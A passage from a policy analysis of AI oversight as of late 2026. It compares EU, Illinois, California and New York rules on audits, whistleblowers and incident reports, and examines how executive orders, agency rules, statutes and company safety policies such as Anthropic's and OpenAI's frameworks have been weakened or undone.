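The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, left these powers over general-purpose models in place, and enforcement for frontier developers began on the original schedule. The amendments mainly postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. From December 2, 2026, they also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit depictions of people without their consent. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives these dates.

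### Invited and required access for auditors

Auditors gain access to a company's internal information either because the company invites them or because a law requires it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, is an example of invited access, based on internal data Anthropic provided about how fast its models were improving. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration.

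METR, an auditor with no legal powers, therefore reached an unwelcome conclusion and published it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since other developers could copy whatever the evidence showed was speeding up AI research. Even so, because of the redactions, other researchers have to take much of the estimate on trust.

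From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an outside audit every year. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, or make the auditor read the material on its premises. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

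| | METR at Anthropic | Illinois audit | EU evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it takes place | Anthropic | The law, every year | The Commission |
| Who picks the outside body | Anthropic, by giving it access | The developer | The Commission |
| What it examines | How fast the models are improving | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework | Whether the developer complies with the Act, or whether the model poses a systemic risk |
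| What it can see | The data Anthropic shares | Everything reasonably necessary | As much as the developer's own employees |
| What the regulator gets | The published version | A redacted report | The full results |
| What the public gets | A redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | No guaranteed publication |

An Illinois auditor has a stronger right to see evidence than METR had, but a narrower job. METR investigated a question that people outside Anthropic wanted answered, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has a framework that covers the ten subjects and follows it. The auditor can go somewhat further because the law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and checking those statements requires examining the facts behind them.

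Redactions could cause the same problem in Illinois as they did with METR. If an auditor finds that a model failed three of 20 hacking tests and that staff left the failures out of the published summary, the auditor must report this as a material deviation. The developer then prepares the public copy and can redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy. If they suspect that the developer hid too much, they will probably have to start an investigation or a lawsuit to see the rest.

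Experience in other industries suggests several conditions for an independent audit, and the law meets only some of them. It prevents the auditor's fee from depending on the result and gives the auditor access to evidence, but the developer chooses the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work. Rewind 93.5 reports that concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information. Clear qualifications are useful regardless of who asked for them, but the confidentiality provisions give developers considerable control over what information leaves the company.

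In Europe, the Commission chooses the experts who test models for it, and must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. That is a much better safeguard, although it may rule out many of the best evaluators because the field has so few capable ones. The Code also provides for outside evaluators. In June, the AI Office was still asking what should count as qualified and independent, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop on the subject.

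### Employees who report from inside

An employee may know about a failed test that no auditor would think to ask about. California and Illinois protect employees who report such problems, and the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* describes its protections as additional to those employees already had. New York's law has no such protections, so employees there must rely on general employment law.

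In Illinois, a developer can't silence or punish a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. They must show the reports to directors and officers every quarter, except any director or officer accused in the report.

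The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover outside evaluators, or a salesperson who learns that a customer got a model without its safeguards, though the salesperson may have rights under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Covered employees can report to state or federal authorities, to a superior, or to a colleague with power to investigate, but this law doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist.

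The law also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but it refers to reports made under section 30, which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower protections. Other exemptions may still keep a report private, but an engineer deciding whether to call the attorney general would want to be sure that it will stay private. Legislators could correct the section number in a day.

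Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the EU's AI Office has set up an online tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, with measures to keep submissions confidential.

### Which group gains most

Regulators gain the most from these laws. The European Commission gains far more than American state regulators, because it gets every kind of leverage over developers while they mostly receive information. That information is still useful, especially the regular summaries of risks from internal use, because a regulator that first learns of a model when it is released has already lost most of its chances to act.

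Illinois gives auditors a right of access, but only from 2028, and they can't make a developer follow their recommendations. The attorney general can sue over a violation that an audit uncovers.

The public mainly gains access to documents. A large developer that publishes no framework will be breaking the law, so researchers will no longer have to guess whether a silent company has done nothing, as they did with the 2023 White House commitments. But New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2028 and 2029. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the regulator only "may" review their reports, while it must review those from developers.

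In Europe, businesses that build products on another company's model have the strongest position of any outsiders. If one of them complains and the Commission opens a case as a result, the Commission must hear its views before closing the case without a decision on a fine. A hospital attacked by an escaped AI agent has no similar right under the procedural rules, but it can use the complaint tool or sue the developer under ordinary national law.

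### How much rests on the companies' own documents

Under the state laws, a developer decides which dangers to test for, runs the tests, assesses the results and writes the summary that the public reads. It also decides whether an event was serious enough to report. A developer with a weak framework can be careless and still comply fully with these laws. The laws would not stop a company from publishing a framework as weak as most of those Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025.

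The EU also depends on company documents, at least at first. Company staff write the answers to its information requests, and a false answer may go unnoticed unless somebody can compare it with the model or the logs. The Commission's power to run its own tests is the main exception to this dependence among the four laws. Its small technical staff is therefore a more serious problem than it would be for a regulator that only collected reports.

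Illinois could reduce its dependence on developers without creating a new agency or giving the state power to block releases. The legislature could require developers to send the full audit report to the attorney general, under the same confidentiality that covers incident reports. It could also have the state choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Large developers must already pay a share of the cost of administering the law, so the state has a way to collect the money.

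## Which forms of oversight survive political and commercial change

Illinois legislators could repeal the state's annual audit requirement before the first audit takes place in 2028, and Congress could override it with a federal law. Either would be much more work than dropping a voluntary pledge. Since 2023 the United States has changed presidents, the European Union has amended its AI Act, and leading developers have rewritten their safety policies, so several cases now show how easily each kind of oversight can be undone.

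### What it takes to undo each instrument

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Follow its own governance rules, if it has any |
| Executive order | The President | Sign another order |
| Agency rule | The agency | Propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court will accept |
| Recent agency rule | Congress and the President | Pass a resolution by simple majorities before a deadline |
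| State law | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | Pass a new law |
| Federal statute | Congress and the President | Pass a new law, which usually needs 60 of the 100 senators |

A president can revoke an executive order in a day without explaining why, but an agency has to give reasons for repealing a rule. In 1981 the US road safety agency dropped a rule that would have made carmakers install airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that most carmakers would choose belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule just as it must justify making one. The agency had not done so, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The government issued a new version of the rule the next year.

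*FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, set limits on this protection. An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

Even an informal policy can be hard to end once people rely on it. In 2017 the US government tried to end a programme that shielded from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The programme had started as a memo, without public comment. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked the attempt because officials had not considered keeping part of the programme or how far people depended on it.

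A patient administration can usually repeal a rule. If an agency wanted to stop requiring incident reports from AI developers, it would have to address the evidence behind the rule and explain why requiring a shorter report wouldn't be enough. That might take a year or two, and developers would have to keep reporting in the meantime.

Congress can act faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. It has roughly 60 working days to cancel a new rule, and it gets a new period in the next session if the rule was issued late in the current one. Once Congress cancels a rule, the agency can't issue a substantially similar one unless a new law allows it. If an agency began a contested AI rule in January 2027 and needed 23 months, it would finish in December 2028, late enough for the Congress elected that November to cancel the rule.

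Statutes are the form of oversight that is hardest to pass and to remove. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). To pass an AI law, they would normally need the votes of four Republican senators and either President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

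### The 2023 executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* uses the revocation to argue that AI policy is brittle when it depends on a cooperative executive branch.

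Voluntary testing lasted longer than the duty to report. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in June 2026 the center was working with both companies and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both sides had reasons to continue, since the government got an early look at new models and the companies got help from national security experts.

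The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule limited exports of advanced AI chips to many countries, and companies were due to comply from May 15. On May 13 the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, even though a published regulation should have been harder to undo. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that a senior official had already told staff not to enforce it, while the formal notice of repeal was still to come.

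*State Farm* offered little protection here because Congress had exempted export control decisions from ordinary court review, and judges presume that they can't review a decision not to enforce a rule. The department had also issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, before considering public comments.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The Justice Department's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) established the task force on January 9.

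Other parts of the plan went more slowly. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a review of state laws by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In May, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* listed it as stalled.

The administration's clearest success was in Colorado. A 2024 state law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and other important matters. xAI sued in April 2026. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported that the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On May 14, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many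 important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The federal suit may not have been decisive, since Colorado had already postponed the law once. In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement saying that federal law could override laws like Colorado's, even though Colorado had already repealed its law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The next month, the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

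The order may have had more effect on bills than on laws. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, describe a Utah bill on AI safety that won unanimous support in committee but failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. They also say that an Arizona proposal on labelling AI-made media lost momentum after the order, though they had worked on that proposal and bills stall for many reasons. Connecticut and Illinois passed AI laws in 2026 despite the order, and the Utah bill's sponsor plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

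Congress could pass a law overriding state laws, known as pre-emption, which the order couldn't do. So far it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a year later, would have stopped states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of the act's sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom expects pre-emption to get harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adding laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)).

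### Why laws are most vulnerable just before they start

The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, postponing those rules by 16 months and giving systems built into products an extra year. It was the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

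One reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That is a better reason than most, though the delay rewarded companies that had put off preparing. The Omnibus was only partly a retreat, since it also added new bans and gave the AI Office a bigger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

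The Diffusion Rule, Colorado's law and the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were all withdrawn or changed shortly before companies had to comply. The US government abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before that point, and Colorado replaced its law less than seven weeks before. By then, companies can see what compliance will cost, but the people a law protects have not yet received benefits they would miss. Once a law is in force, companies have already paid for much of the compliance work and may want their rivals to remain bound by it.

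The EU's duties for general-purpose models fit this explanation, since they had applied for almost a year and the Omnibus left them in place. But those duties also had a finished code of practice, which the high-risk rules lacked. If the start date matters, legislators could begin with a duty that costs developers little, such as incident reporting, soon after a law passes and add the more expensive ones later.

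### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own limits

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been its main safety promise since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. On February 24, 2026, the company dropped that commitment and published a new version of the policy.

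Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its danger thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that one company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone, including security against the most capable state hackers.

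The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it has not matched them.

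Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and the second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but decided an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

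Others were less forgiving. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. One commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The footnote is a fair legal answer to that complaint, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that many of them misunderstand.

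OpenAI had loosened its own limits earlier. It used to say it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a "high-risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical-risk" one if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025).

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking ability. It had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also said that the company would revise its framework again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released Astra on September 3 with stronger protections. OpenAI used to judge a model's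 risk after adding safeguards, so whether the old limit would have allowed the release depends on how well the protections work.

Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months, almost twice as long as President Biden's executive order. But the company said the promise had never required it to pause while its rivals carried on. It gave up the promise before it became hard to keep, much as governments abandoned laws just before they were due to take effect. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run, so a company may still show restraint after withdrawing a promise to do so, though outsiders have no way to require it.

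### What keeps a voluntary promise alive

Promises to maintain something a company has already built seem to last longer than promises of future restraint. Anthropic developed filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them, and it kept them when it rewrote the policy in 2026. Anthropic had already paid to develop the filters, so switching them off would save relatively little, and the company would have to explain itself if someone then misused a model.

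Reputation gives some protection, but it's hard to find signs that breaking the trust of outside observers lost Anthropic much business. Six months after the change, its annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Customers have more influence if they put a safeguard in a contract, because they can sue if the developer removes it. For example, a hospital could require 60 days' notice before any change to the safeguards on an AI agent that handles patient records.

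A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its material risks to investors, who can sue over false or misleading statements. This is an advantage over the FTC Act, which private citizens can't enforce. But a company can warn investors that it may change its safety policy at any time, which would make it hard to argue that a later change had misled them.

Rivals' promises can strengthen or weaken a commitment. Under its policy, Anthropic will try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. OpenAI's 2025 clause let it follow a less careful company. Conditional promises are also fragile in a group. Suppose that five developers each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise in any year, and all are released as soon as one breaks it. The chance that the promise still holds after three years is about 21%, compared with 73% for a single company whose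 promise doesn't depend on the others.

A company's governance can slow changes to its safety policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interests. But Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. If it gave 60 days' notice before weakening a safeguard, employees and critics could respond while the board might still reconsider.

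State laws now require developers to publish and follow a framework, but the biggest companies have put their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic has a compliance framework, and OpenAI published one in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said its document applied the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which also included practices that went beyond the law. A regulator can probably hold each company to its legal document, but the more ambitious promises may remain in policies that the company can rewrite on its own.

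### How a law can stop working without repeal

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get independent advice on science and technology. It stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the statute, so the office still exists in law without any staff. Similarly, a single budget could leave an AI regulator unable to test a model, even though only a new statute could remove its powers.

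An agency can also have staff and choose not to use them, as the Commerce Department did with the Diffusion Rule. The Asterisk essay recommends giving someone else the power to act then. Under a proposed federal law to protect AI whistleblowers, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department didn't decide within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court. A hostile department could still reject the complaint quickly, but it would have to record its decision. The essay acknowledges that spreading power this way can also slow a future government with good policies.

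Company policies can weaken in the same way. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Whichever account is right, a framework can stay unchanged on a company's website while the people who carry it out move to other work.

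### When a rule should be easy to change

Durability is a disadvantage if the rule is wrong. For example, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research referred to fitting two years of progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant overall progress in AI, not researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition again to settle how it applies when help from AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If Congress had put the February wording in a statute, developers and regulators might have spent years arguing about what it meant. But Anthropic was redefining a limit on its own conduct, and outsiders had to trust its reasons.

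The government may also have been right to drop the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, and limits on chip exports to friendly countries had obvious drawbacks. But the department discarded the useful parts too. The rule would have created an export category for model weights, as Harvard Law Review notes, and the department had no such category when it tried to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. The category might not have covered people who use a model online without receiving its weights, but it would have given officials a clearer starting point. In both *State Farm* and *Regents*, the Supreme Court faulted an agency for not considering whether to keep part of what it was abolishing. Requiring agencies to give reasons can therefore improve a repeal as well as delay it.

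Expiry dates are another way to correct mistakes. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have ended its audit and transparency duties after three years, along with its broadest limits on state laws, unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, the Utah bill's sponsor, objected that even three years was too long to limit state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Expiry dates suit technical thresholds because they make legislators reconsider the numbers. They are much less suitable for audit and incident-reporting requirements, which a deadlocked Congress could let lapse without anyone having to argue that they were a mistake.
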